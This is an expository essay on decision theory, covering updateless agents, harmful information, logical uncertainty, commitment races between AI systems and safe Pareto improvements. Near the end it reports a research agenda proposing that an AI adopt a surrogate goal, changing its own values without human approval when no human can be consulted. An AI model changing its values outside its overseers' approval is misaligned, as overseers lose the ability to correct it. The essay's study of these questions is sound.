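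Information has a simpler effect when it arrives in private. In one of their games, each side searches one of two places for treasure, and they split it if both find it. If neither knows where it is, each expects half. Telling only the defender raises the defender's expected share to three quarters, while telling both leaves it at half. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer note that in games of pure conflict like this one, receiving information never leaves a player worse off. To find games in which a competent and loyal adviser does harm, Mattsson and colleagues had to look at conflicts where the two sides' interests partly coincide.

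In the first of these, the world is in state A or state B with equal probability. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker simultaneously chooses L or R. The defender's payoff is listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Decline to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Wrong guess | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, the defender declines because the loss from a wrong guess is so large. The attacker expects this and chooses R, so the defender gets 3. Now suppose the attacker knows that the defender has an AI adviser that can see the state and report it privately. Guessing correctly gives the defender 1 more than declining, whatever the attacker does, so the AI always reports the state. The attacker expects a correct guess and chooses L. The defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2 in both states.

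The second game is a bigger problem for the idea that a policy can replace ignorance. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can launch a major attack, a minor one or none. The AI knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly before the attacker chooses. The defender's payoff is again listed first.

| Attacker's choice | Payoffs if the defender is strong | Payoffs if the defender is weak |
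|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| None | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker who doesn't know the defender's strength expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so they choose the minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the AI present, a strong defender does better if the AI proves that the defender is strong, since the attacker then stays away. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, each half the time, for an average of −3.5.

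In both games the AI's only goal is what is best for the defender, and it makes no mistakes. It does harm because it chooses what to say after seeing the state, and the attacker knows this. Mattsson and colleagues point out that the AI could restore the result the defender would get with no adviser if it could commit in advance to saying nothing informative. They therefore read the two games as examples of the value of commitment, and cite *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014), which measures how much a player can gain by committing to a strategy before the others move, both in the most extreme cases and on average in randomly generated games. The paper treats committing to a single act separately from committing to a mixed strategy, which chooses among several acts with fixed probabilities.

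Silence is not the best policy an informed adviser could have here. Subtracting 1 from each of the defender's payoffs makes the first two rows of the guessing game identical to a standard example in Conitzer (2016), *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. In that example, the player who can commit gets 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to the second row, and almost 2.5 by committing to play the first row slightly less than half the time. The defender's corresponding payoffs are 2, 3 and almost 3.5.

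| Defender in the guessing game | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Has no adviser, and the attacker knows it | 3 |
| Has an adviser, and the attacker cannot see any policy | 2 |
| Has an adviser, and visibly always declines to guess | 3 |
| Has an adviser, and visibly guesses just under half the time | Almost 3.5 |

The attacker still chooses R in the last case because the defender is still more likely to decline than to guess. In the game with strong and weak defenders, suppose an adviser visibly proved the defender's strength in just under two thirds of the cases where the defender is strong. This would raise the average from 2 to about 2.33. When the adviser stayed silent, the attacker would still have enough doubt to prefer a minor attack.

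So these games show that an adviser needs a policy the attacker can see, not that defenders are better off without informed advisers. Conitzer notes that merely announcing a commitment is useless in his example, because the other side knows the player could always gain 1 by breaking it. If an attacker can confirm that a defender has no AI adviser but cannot check how an adviser decides what to reveal, removing the adviser raises the defender's payoff from 2 to 3 in the first game and from −3.5 to 2 in the second. Mattsson and colleagues prove that such games exist but do not estimate how common they are. Neither game depends on an unusually accurate predictor, since the attacker only has to know that the adviser exists and what its goal is.

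### Penalties for knowing

A visible policy does not protect an agent from someone who punishes it simply for having learned something. Yudkowsky allows this exception to his view that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant. He calls such a punisher perverse and expects it to lose by its own behaviour. In the car sale, a buyer who refused to deal with any seller who had inspected the car, even one whose policy they could see, would give up a gain of 10 each time. A seller who would be fined for inspecting should also stay ignorant if the fine is more than 2, the amount the knowledge adds to their total.

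Penalties for knowing are common, but few are of this kind. A judge may dismiss a juror who has read about the case, and a school will not let a pupil sit an exam after seeing the questions. The juror may intend to disregard what they read, but the court cannot check. These rules exist because policies are hard to verify, and they would be less necessary if people could prove how they would use what they knew.

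Other penalties are meant to keep people ignorant. A salesperson may withdraw a discount if the customer leaves to compare prices. A customer who has not compared prices may pay too much, so if most customers give in, Yudkowsky's expectation that the punisher will lose does not hold. But this threat works like the blackmail in earlier examples. If the salesperson can predict that a customer will compare prices with or without the discount, withdrawing it only risks losing the sale, so the customer's policy protects them. The exception is then limited to parties that punish knowledge even when they can see that the knowledge will do no harm and the punishment will deter nobody. Such parties seem rare outside invented examples.

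Sometimes the penalty comes from the agent's own feelings, as with the theatregoer who did not want to hear the murderer's name. A policy can determine what a person does with bad news but not how much it upsets them. Such distress is very common, and Neth mentions fear of bad news as one reason patients refuse medical tests. The distress counts against taking the test just as a fee would. If a result would improve a patient's decisions by 30 but cause distress worth 50, the patient should refuse the test, regardless of how anyone else would respond.

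### Doubting one's own reasoning

Neth's own argument for refusing information applies to a much wider range of agents. Good's theorem requires agents to be certain that they will conditionalize. Neth thinks this certainty is unreasonable, because how someone will reason tomorrow is an empirical matter. They might have a stroke, or make one of the errors that psychologists have documented. Someone who gave such errors zero probability, and did conditionalize, would still give them zero probability after learning that they had taken a drug that causes such errors. Neth adds that AI systems, like all other physical agents, can also malfunction.

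In his simplest example, someone will toss a fair coin twice, and Ann can bet on the second toss. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so she plans not to bet. She can see the first toss before deciding, but she thinks that if she does, there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% sure that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then bet, at an expected loss of 50 cents by her present probabilities. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, and she should refuse to look.

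The first toss could not have helped Ann in that case. In a second example it can, because the coin may be biased and seeing one toss raises the chance of the same result next time to two thirds. Ann can now make a small bet, which wins or loses $1, or a reckless one, which wins $2 or loses $10. If she updates correctly, she makes the small bet on the side that came up and expects to gain a third of a dollar. If she becomes overconfident, she makes the reckless bet, which by her present reckoning loses $2 on average. (Neth has her become 90% confident, but at exactly 90% the two bets look equally good to her, so she needs to be slightly more confident than that.) The value of looking is

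(1/3)(1 − ε) − 2ε,

which is negative if ε is above one in seven.

Neth proves that even a tiny doubt can make some free information harmful. Suppose the correct probability of an event after some observation is r, but the agent might mistakenly arrive at a higher probability q. There is always a bet with odds between the two that the agent would accept only by mistake. If r is 50% and q is 60%, one such bet wins 9 if the event happens and loses 11 if it doesn't. The agent should take it only if the event is more than 55% likely, and at the correct probability it loses 1 on average. If this bet is the only decision the agent faces, the observation can only hurt. The proof assumes that such stakes are available and that the agent's errors are unrelated to which act is best, so that its mistakes never happen to help.

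By the theorem, every agent with such doubts has some decision for which it should refuse free information, but such decisions need not be common. In Ann's second example, she should still look at the first toss if she thinks the chance of overconfidence is 5%, since looking is worth about 22 cents. For most decisions, a small risk of error reduces the value of information without making it negative.

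Neth assumes that Ann is a sophisticated chooser, but updateless choice removes part of her problem. Before the first toss, an updateless Ann can adopt the policy of making the small bet on whichever side comes up. This policy is worth a third of a dollar, and she can follow it even if she later becomes convinced that the reckless bet is better. Her faulty probabilities do no harm because she never acts on them.

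However, someone who might update incorrectly might also fail to follow a policy. If Ann has a probability δ of making the reckless bet despite her policy, looking is worth (1/3)(1 − δ) − 2δ, and she should again refuse to look if δ is above one in seven. With a policy, she no longer needs to trust her future beliefs, but she does need to trust that she will comply, which was already a condition of the proof. This may be an improvement, because she can write down a simple rule and have someone check that she followed it, which is easier than checking how she weighed the evidence. But no physical agent can be certain of complying, so Neth's argument still applies to updateless agents in a modified form.

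Neth finds the same pattern in everyday life, where the risk of error is often large. A patient whose blood test shows a slight rise within the normal range may see a worrying trend and ask for unnecessary tests. Investors who check their shares every day may react to random movements. People may avoid a manipulative acquaintance even if everything that person says is true. An investor can follow a rule of rebalancing once a year whatever the market does. This rule has little downside and leaves them free to read the news, but many people will do better not to look at the market.

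Blind grading is harder to replace with a policy. A teacher who knows that George got an A on his last paper may give that too much weight when marking the next one. The teacher can resolve to ignore the name, but the bias may affect how good the paper seems before any rule about marks applies. Students also need a reason to believe that the marking was fair. They can check that the office removed the names from the papers, but not whether a teacher who saw the names ignored them.

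## Can thinking still hurt an updateless agent?

The proof that an informed policy is never worse than a blind one assumes that computing uses no resources and that the prior stays fixed. But a real agent learns things while working out which policy is best. Some of them, such as what another player will do, may be things an updateful agent would have reason to avoid learning.

### Facts an agent could work out

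Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. The definition of pi determines this digit, but nobody knows it, so it seems reasonable to give each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has.

Standard decision theory does not allow for thinking to hurt, because it treats an agent as certain of everything that follows from what it knows. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) gives the example of someone who wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. Someone with unlimited computing power would never pass, but many people would pass on all but the easiest numbers. In the paper's model, the agent chooses an algorithm before it sees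 the number, and it can assign some probability to mathematical falsehoods, such as 91 being prime.

Thinking usually helps such an agent. Halpern and colleagues imagine a valuable secret in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits tells the agent nothing about the secret, but it cuts the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million.

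Updateless decision theory originally assumed that the agent had ample computing power, so the question of whether thinking could hurt it did not arise. A contributor to the discussion of the LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* explains why the assumption matters. The agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an observation only narrows down which of them it might be in. A calculation can show that some of those worlds were never possible. That changes the value the agent assigns to whole policies, so choosing by policy does not automatically protect it from being hurt by thinking.

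### A mugging over a digit of pi

Nesov's follow-up to counterfactual mugging, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with a digit of pi. With the stakes used earlier, the predictor asks for 100 if a certain distant digit is even. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays 1,000, but only if the agent would have paid had it been even. An agent that cannot calculate the digit thinks odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying has an expected value of 450, as with the coin.

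Suppose the agent calculates the digit and finds that it is even. Unlike the result of a coin toss, this digit could not have been different. If the agent now compares policies using what it knows, paying costs 100 and can never gain anything, so it refuses. The predictor can foresee this. Under the agent's earlier probabilities, doing the calculation lowered its expected payoff by 450, even though it never updated on an observation.

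The predictor must forecast what the agent would do in an impossible case, and simply running the agent will not work. An agent that pays only when it finds the digit is odd would calculate correctly in the simulation too, so it would collect the reward when the digit was odd and keep its 100 when the digit was even. Nesov's predictor therefore replaces the part of the agent's program that checks the digit with the answer "even", then checks whether the edited program pays.

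Dai objected that there is no objectively right way to make such edits, because saying what an agent would do if zero were odd requires choosing an arbitrary change to its program. But he accepted a version in which the predictor works out what the agent would do if told that the digit was even, since the predictor can run the program on that message. The problem is therefore well defined for some predictors, though not for every mathematical fact that could replace the digit.

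*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that consistency seems to require the agent to go on paying once it knows the digit. Suppose an AI cannot yet calculate the digit and has to write the program that will face the predictor, and that program will have all the computing power it needs. The AI's only relevant choice is whether the program pays when asked. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that, at the stakes used here, wins 1,000 if the digit is odd and loses 100 if it is even. An AI that thinks the two equally likely accepts, so it writes a program that pays even when the digit seems as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. Any agent that expects to know more mathematics later is in the same position towards its future self as the AI is towards the program.

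Giving up calculation would be a poor solution for the agent. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for an agent that pays in the mugging but still calculates the digit if someone offers an ordinary bet on it. Suppose the agent faces both the mugging and an ordinary bet, in which it wins 100 for correctly guessing whether the digit is odd or even and loses 100 for guessing wrong.

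| Agent | Mugging | Ordinary bet | Total expected by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never calculates the digit | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Calculates it and updates | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Calculates it for the bet, but pays the predictor regardless | 450 | 100 | 550 |

The notes propose that the agent should choose which program to run next, instead of choosing an act. It does not calculate the digit while choosing, but the program it picks may. The best program behaves like the agent in the last row. Knowing mathematics then does no more harm than knowing how a coin landed, and the agent can use the mathematics elsewhere.

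But programs are harder to judge than the policies in earlier examples. A policy for the coin is a list of two acts, and the agent can check both. A program that will do mathematics its author has not done may act in ways the author cannot foresee, so the agent may have to choose it without checking everything it will do.

### Deals that depend on a calculation

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) uses a similar case to raise a question about bargaining. One agent cares only about paperclips and another only about staples. The millionth digit of pi determines which of them controls the universe and what it can produce.

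| Millionth digit | Who has control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Even | The staple maker | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |
| Odd | The paperclip maker | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples |

Before either knows the digit, both would like to agree that whoever gets control will hand it to the other. The paperclip maker then expects 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips instead of 5 × 10⁹, and the staple maker gains as much in staples. The digit is odd. The paperclip maker checks the calculation, and the staple maker asks for control. A paperclip maker that updates on the calculation refuses, because it now knows that it would lose every paperclip it could have made by keeping the deal.

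Both agents want this deal beforehand, and they only need to be the kind of agent that keeps it. Thinking hurts more when agents want different deals, because each has a reason to settle the terms before the other does.

### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can dare or swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

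| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A driver who is sure that the other will dare does best to swerve, which gets them 1 instead of −9. So a driver who throws away the steering wheel in full view gets 5, and the other driver, who sees this, gets 1. The second driver would have done better by not looking, or by throwing out their own wheel first.

This can happen even if the drivers can't see each other. If one can work out how the other thinks, it may conclude that the other has decided to dare, and so swerve. If the other driver expects this, it has a strong reason to dare. Kokotajlo therefore says that coming "first" depends on how much an agent has learned about the other before it commits, not on clock time. An agent that commits after a moment's thought can come first even if the other agent finished thinking years earlier.

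Suppose a driver thinks there is a probability y that the other driver will work out its commitment and respond to it, and otherwise the other has already committed to daring. Committing to dare without further thought is worth

5y − 9(1 − y) = 14y − 9.

A driver can instead think first and then respond to what the other driver has done. Assume that if both drivers think first, both swerve. Thinking first is then worth 3y + (1 − y) = 1 + 2y, so committing blindly is better if y is above five sixths. When y is 90%, committing blindly is worth 3.6 and thinking first is worth 2.8. But if both drivers start with this estimate, both commit, and each gets −9.

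Neither driver made a mistake by its own prior. Being updateless doesn't prevent the crash either, because a driver that chooses its policy by this prior will dare no matter what it later learns. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

Commitments can conflict even when neither side means to bully the other. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing unreasonable demands severely, but they disagree about what is reasonable. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

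The two theories can disagree by a small amount. Suppose two agents divide a resource. The first values its share, x, at x, and the second values its share, 1 − x, at the square root of 1 − x. Nash's solution gives the first agent about 66.7%, and the other solution gives it about 61.8%. An agent that claims two thirds in good faith may end up in conflict with one that regards any claim above 61.8% as bullying.

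Attaching a condition to the commitment may not solve the problem. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, considers two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could have promised to drop the demand if it discovered a conflict. But an agent known to drop its demand gives the other a reason to insist on a high one, so each may prefer a commitment without that condition.

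### What Yudkowsky and Soto disagree about

Yudkowsky disagrees that updateless agents are afraid of information. He sees learning as reacting to new information the way one's past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant, except when it faces perverse punishers.

A commenter, StrivingForLegibility, argues that if an agent calculates that knowing a fact would have negative value, the calculation must include at least one situation in which the agent would misuse the fact. The agent can then correct its policy for that situation, at worst by doing what it would have done without the fact.

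Martín Soto argued that updatelessness leaves most bargaining problems unsolved, but he accepts that a well-designed updateless agent does not avoid facts, and says he exaggerated when he described it as scared of them. Such an agent uses its prior to decide which facts may affect which acts. Soto objects that this decision can be wrong. Letting an act depend on what the other player does allows the agent to respond well, but it also lets the other player influence what the agent does. In Chicken, a driver who responds to the other's choice avoids the crash but encourages the other to drive straight.

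Soto argues that learning everything and then deciding which facts to use only moves the problem to that later decision. If the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, other players can influence the agent through it. If it does not, the agent has in effect decided in advance, and may have decided badly.

Thinking can still hurt an updateless agent while it is choosing its policy, because no policy yet governs how it will use what it finds. StrivingForLegibility is right about any harm the agent can foresee. By the proof for policies, an agent that assigns negative value to a fact must have overlooked the policy of ignoring it. But the agent has to discover the harm by evaluating its policy, which in Chicken means working out how the other driver would respond. If it learns partway through that the other driver has committed to dare, it needs to have decided how to respond before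 doing the thinking that would show it had to decide.

The three also disagree about how often sensible agents will end up in a race. Yudkowsky thinks this happens only to agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose he and another player are dividing 10, he considers 5 each fair, and the other player demands 6. He would accept with a probability slightly below five sixths, so that the other player expects slightly less than 5 and gains nothing by demanding more.

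StrivingForLegibility recommends the same approach in Chicken. Suppose the fair payoff is 3, which each driver gets if both swerve. If one driver has committed to dare, the other can dare with probability d. The committed driver then expects 5 − 14d, which is at most 3 if d is at least 1/7. A driver with this policy can safely find out what the other has done, because the policy gives the other no reason to commit first.

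However, the policy deters only drivers who take it into account. A driver who committed without considering it still dares, and the responding driver's expected payoff falls from 1 to about −0.43. Two drivers with different ideas of fairness may also punish each other's offers, even if each thinks their own offer is generous. Soto sees no convincing reason to expect that agents with different priors will settle on compatible policies. Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky has agreed that there is a structural problem he cannot resolve, and says he was describing what a solution would have to look like.

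### Sealing off a thought, or forgetting it

If some conclusions are dangerous, an agent could reach them in a sandbox that passes on only what is needed. The sandbox could calculate a digit of pi and use it to place an ordinary bet without passing anything to the rest of the agent. Or the agent could calculate the digit outside a sandbox, use it and then forget it. Soto grants that this works when the agent knows in advance where it will need the fact. For example, if it needs the digit only to answer a quiz show question, it can calculate the digit on stage, answer and delete the result.

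Forgetting a calculation protects an agent less than destroying a letter does, because the agent can recalculate a forgotten digit as soon as the predictor asks for money. To stay ignorant, it has to resolve not to recalculate, and an agent that can keep this resolution could equally resolve to pay while remembering the digit. This kind of ignorance is also hard to prove to others, because the agent already has everything it needs to recalculate the digit.

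A sandbox also needs a rule for what to let out. In Chicken, a sealed-off process might find that the other driver has committed to dare. If it passes this on, the agent swerves, and the other driver can exploit that. If it never passes on such findings, the agent may crash when a warning would have saved it. The agent must choose between these rules before it knows what the process will find, which is the decision Soto described.

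### Updating on calculations but not on observations

Another suggestion is that the agent stay updateless about what it observes but update on whatever it calculates. It would still pay the driver who rescued it from the desert, and would pay in counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin. It would also never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly.

The view's main defender accepts that an updateless agent loses in the version with a digit of pi, but replies that such cases are probably rare. The agent could also guard against them by binding itself beforehand, as an EDT agent can if it expects to face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. This seems an acceptable drawback where nobody is trying to exploit the agent.

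Soto doubts that the line is sharp. One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagines a safe that contains an ordinary fact about the world and whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Until the agent solves the problem, it knows neither the combination nor the contents, and not knowing one feels the same as not knowing the other. Reading a calculator's display is similarly hard to classify, because the agent learns mathematics by making an observation.

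The more serious difficulty is that other agents may not follow the same rule. Two drivers who both accept what they calculate have no reason to race. But if only one of them accepts it, that driver will work out that the other is going to dare, and will swerve and get 1. The rule is safe only if most other agents follow it, and each agent has something to gain by breaking it.

### Committing before looking

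An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that a superintelligence would have little to fear from commitment races because it has no need to hurry. According to the post, another agent's commitment can influence it only once it simulates that agent well enough to discover the commitment. Each side can therefore take as long as it likes to choose its own commitment, provided that it does not look at the other's until it has finished. Threats then fail because they arrive too late to change that choice.

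Both sides might still commit to demands that conflict, so the post adds a rule to limit the damage. For example, two agents are dividing a pie, and each demands 51%. They start with half each. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, then destroys another half point of the other's share for every point its own share is below 51%. They end with 47% each, so they lose six points of the pie when their demands overlap by two.

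The waste grows quickly with the overlap. If both agents demand d per cent under the same rule, each gets 200 − 3d per cent.

| Each demands | Each receives | Share of the pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 66.7% | 0% | 100% |

The rule therefore works well only if the agents already have nearly the same idea of a fair division. According to the post, superintelligences should be able to guess each other's demands closely. But to do that, each must think about how the other reasons, and the proposal depends on neither doing this too accurately before committing.

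The post's author soon became less confident for a similar reason. On 13 April, the author added a note at the top giving the solution a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately. Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, agreeing to yield to anyone who had made an unbreakable demand without knowing about the exception. This helps the agent whenever it meets such an opponent, and it cannot encourage such demands, since the opponents making them did not know about it. But if agents reason this way, they benefit from making unbreakable demands in ignorance after all, which restarts the race to commit.

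The author still thinks the rule might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster. That is useful, but much weaker than the title suggests. It also shows only that waiting to look at the other side does not solve the problem, not that a superintelligence couldn't solve it.

### Commitments that can still be withdrawn

The boomerang protocol tries to remove the danger by changing how agents make commitments. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a public blockchain, and each becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it. Only an agent whose commitment becomes binding later than the other agent's may make this decision depend on the other's decision.

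In the protocol's example, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gains 10 and the one who swerves loses 20. Alice commits to dare one second after the start, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. They would be certain to crash without the protocol, but it lets Bob submit a decision to withdraw unless Alice withdraws first. Alice knows he has this option, so she can safely keep her commitment.

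An additional rule lets them improve on this result. Bob offers to stop his car, admit that Alice is braver and pay her 1 if she stops too. Alice then gets 11 instead of 10, and Bob loses 1 instead of 20.

The delay gives both drivers time to think after committing, and makes it safe for Bob to learn what Alice has done. But Alice still gains her advantage by registering first, so the protocol keeps the incentive to commit before thinking and mainly prevents the crash. It also works only if nobody can make an equally credible commitment elsewhere, which its proposer regards as the hardest part. An agent that has already rewritten its own code, or that others can predict in detail, doesn't need the shared system.

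### Making a collision less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents do not have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct one for Chicken. They give the second player an extra option, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose it, because swerving is always better. But the players can agree in advance to play a symbolic version of Chicken and let its result determine their real acts and payments. For example, if the first dares and the second swerves in the symbolic game, the second concedes in the real game and the first pays the second 3. If both dare, a lottery decides whether they really crash or both swerve.

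| Symbolic result | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that they will play the new game as they would have played the old one. No player is worse off in any of the four cases. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also prove that if players can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the symbolic result, improvements like this exist for almost every game that isn't pure conflict.

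The change does not slow the race, because a driver has as much reason as before to commit without thinking. With the new payoffs, committing blindly is worth 7y − 2 and thinking first is worth 3 + y, so committing blindly is still better when y is above five sixths. But if both drivers commit blindly, each loses 2 instead of 9.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives way. Bob can make the agent care just as much about preventing the rival from burning $100. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob is unharmed if the rival carries out that threat. The rival must be able to trust that the agent treats the two threats alike.

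In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested ways of giving language models such a goal in 101 scenarios. Simply instructing the model worked much less well than either additional training or a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model checks whether a message contains a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to that version in a fresh context. The fresh context matters because a model that had seen that the threat was harmless to its user might be less inclined to give in. The procedure is a sandbox that deliberately withholds this fact from the responding model. It avoids Soto's objection because the designers know in advance exactly which fact to withhold.

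The Center on Long-Term Risk regards safe Pareto improvements as promising partly because agents can use them without agreeing on what is fair, but its agenda also lists several unsolved problems. Agents that expect conflict to do little harm may demand more, just as insured drivers may take more risks, so others may refuse to take part unless they can rule this out. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that commits early to avoid learning too much could therefore lose the chance to use them.

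According to the agenda, advanced AI systems will probably adopt such improvements by default, but the systems or their developers might rule them out by mistake. Developers might, for instance, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

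## What if the starting beliefs were wrong or incomplete?

The proof that an informed policy is never worse than a blind one takes the prior as given, sensible or not. An updateless agent may therefore find out that its starting beliefs were poor and still have to follow the plan it based on them.

An updateless agent can plan for errors in its starting beliefs if it considered them possible. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging might have been weighted so that tails, which brings the reward of 1,000, comes up only one time in twenty. A policy of paying 100 after heads is worth 450 with a fair coin, but 0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 100 = −45 with the weighted one. If the agent always finds out which coin it was before it has to pay, its best policy is to pay for a fair coin and refuse for a weighted one, and an agent that had considered weighted coins will do so. But an agent that had only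 thought of fair coins has no plan for this discovery. If it keeps to the plan it has, it pays 100 while knowing that the bet was bad from the start.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that updateless choice makes any fault in the prior much worse. Updateful agents with different reasonable priors tend to agree eventually, because they see the same evidence. An updateless agent might follow a bad strategy forever because its prior was wrong, even about mathematics if it is also updateless about logic. The essay also notes that supporters of UDT disagree about how far back the prior should go. Some would choose a point before the agent existed, with no knowledge of the universe. A later starting point includes more knowledge, but the agent loses the benefits of policy selection when dealing with anyone who examined it earlier, as in retro blackmail.

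"Forever" is too strong for ordinary mistakes, as the weighted coin shows. The criticism is fair when the prior left out a possibility or gave one too much weight.

### An opponent Alice had not thought of

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) use a version of Chicken to examine incomplete starting beliefs. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first, and she sees the move before she moves. She gets 0 if she dares and the opponent yields, −1 if she yields and the opponent dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal opponent dares only if it predicts that she would yield. A "crazy" opponent always dares. Let p be the prior probability that the opponent is crazy.

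| Alice's policy | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Yield if the opponent dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Yielding is better when p exceeds 1/10. A crazy opponent in this sense can still be rational. It may have predicted Alice wrongly or want a crash. In a more realistic bargaining problem, it might have committed to a demand because of an idea of fairness that Alice has never come across.

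Now suppose that crazy opponents have never occurred to Alice. As far as she can tell, always daring is certain to get her 0, so she adopts that policy. Then the opponent dares, which she had thought impossible. She looks for an explanation and considers for the first time that her opponent might be crazy.

Economists and philosophers call this awareness growth. Conditionalization can't deal with it, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent had in mind. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) therefore splits such a discovery into two updates. The agent first becomes aware of a proposition and then learns whether it is true, and only the second update is ordinary conditionalization.

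### Keeping the plan or replacing the prior

Macé and colleagues describe two ways for an updateless agent to respond. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. Alice still dares, because a normal opponent would have foreseen this and yielded, and she crashes. This approach is consistent, but it can leave an agent with no instructions. For example, a board game player may discover a rule mid-game that forbids the move they had planned.

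An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have held at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy under this new prior that fits what it has already done. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a page that Abram Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the general aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

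The opponent's daring makes open-minded Alice consider that it might be crazy, but she doesn't treat the daring as evidence of craziness. She goes by how likely crazy opponents were before the game began. The table compares her with a closed-minded Alice and an updateful one, using two values of p that open-minded Alice might settle on.

| Alice | Expected payoff if p = 1/2 | Expected payoff if p = 1/20 |
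|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded, always dares | −5 | −0.5 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −0.5 |
| Updateful, always yields to an opponent who dares | −1 | −1 |

When p is 1/2, the open-minded Alice yields and avoids the crash. When p is 1/20, she dares, even though she knows by then that she will crash. Like the agent who takes the box with the bomb, she does so because her policy seldom leads to this situation. Open-mindedness corrects a prior that left something out, but a good policy can still require a terrible act.

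### Where the new prior comes from

There is no settled way to choose p. If Alice divides her probability equally among the kinds of opponent she can think of, p is 1/2. Macé and colleagues consider this unrealistic and suggest that she might instead ask what evolutionary process shaped her opponents and how often it would produce a crazy one. They leave the method open and say that their theory needs a separate theory of how to set priors.

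Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, an agent that learns of a new possibility should keep the ratios between the probabilities of its old ones. If it thought rain was twice as likely as snow, it should still think so after hearing of hail. The rule doesn't specify how likely hail is. It therefore doesn't help Alice, because her only old possibility was the normal opponent, and any value of p satisfies the rule. Macé and colleagues also cite philosophers who reject it as a general rule because a new possibility can affect which of the old ones is more likely.

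The case is harder when someone learns of a new possibility and gets evidence about it at the same time. In an example from *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), a patient thinks he has disease A, B or C. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants and that one of them has been ruled out. If the doctor had ruled out C altogether, the patient could have shared its probability between A and B in proportion to what they had before. But he had never divided C into variants, so his old beliefs don't determine how much probability he should now take away from it. The paper proposes an extended form of Bayesian updating that restricts what his new probabilities can be.

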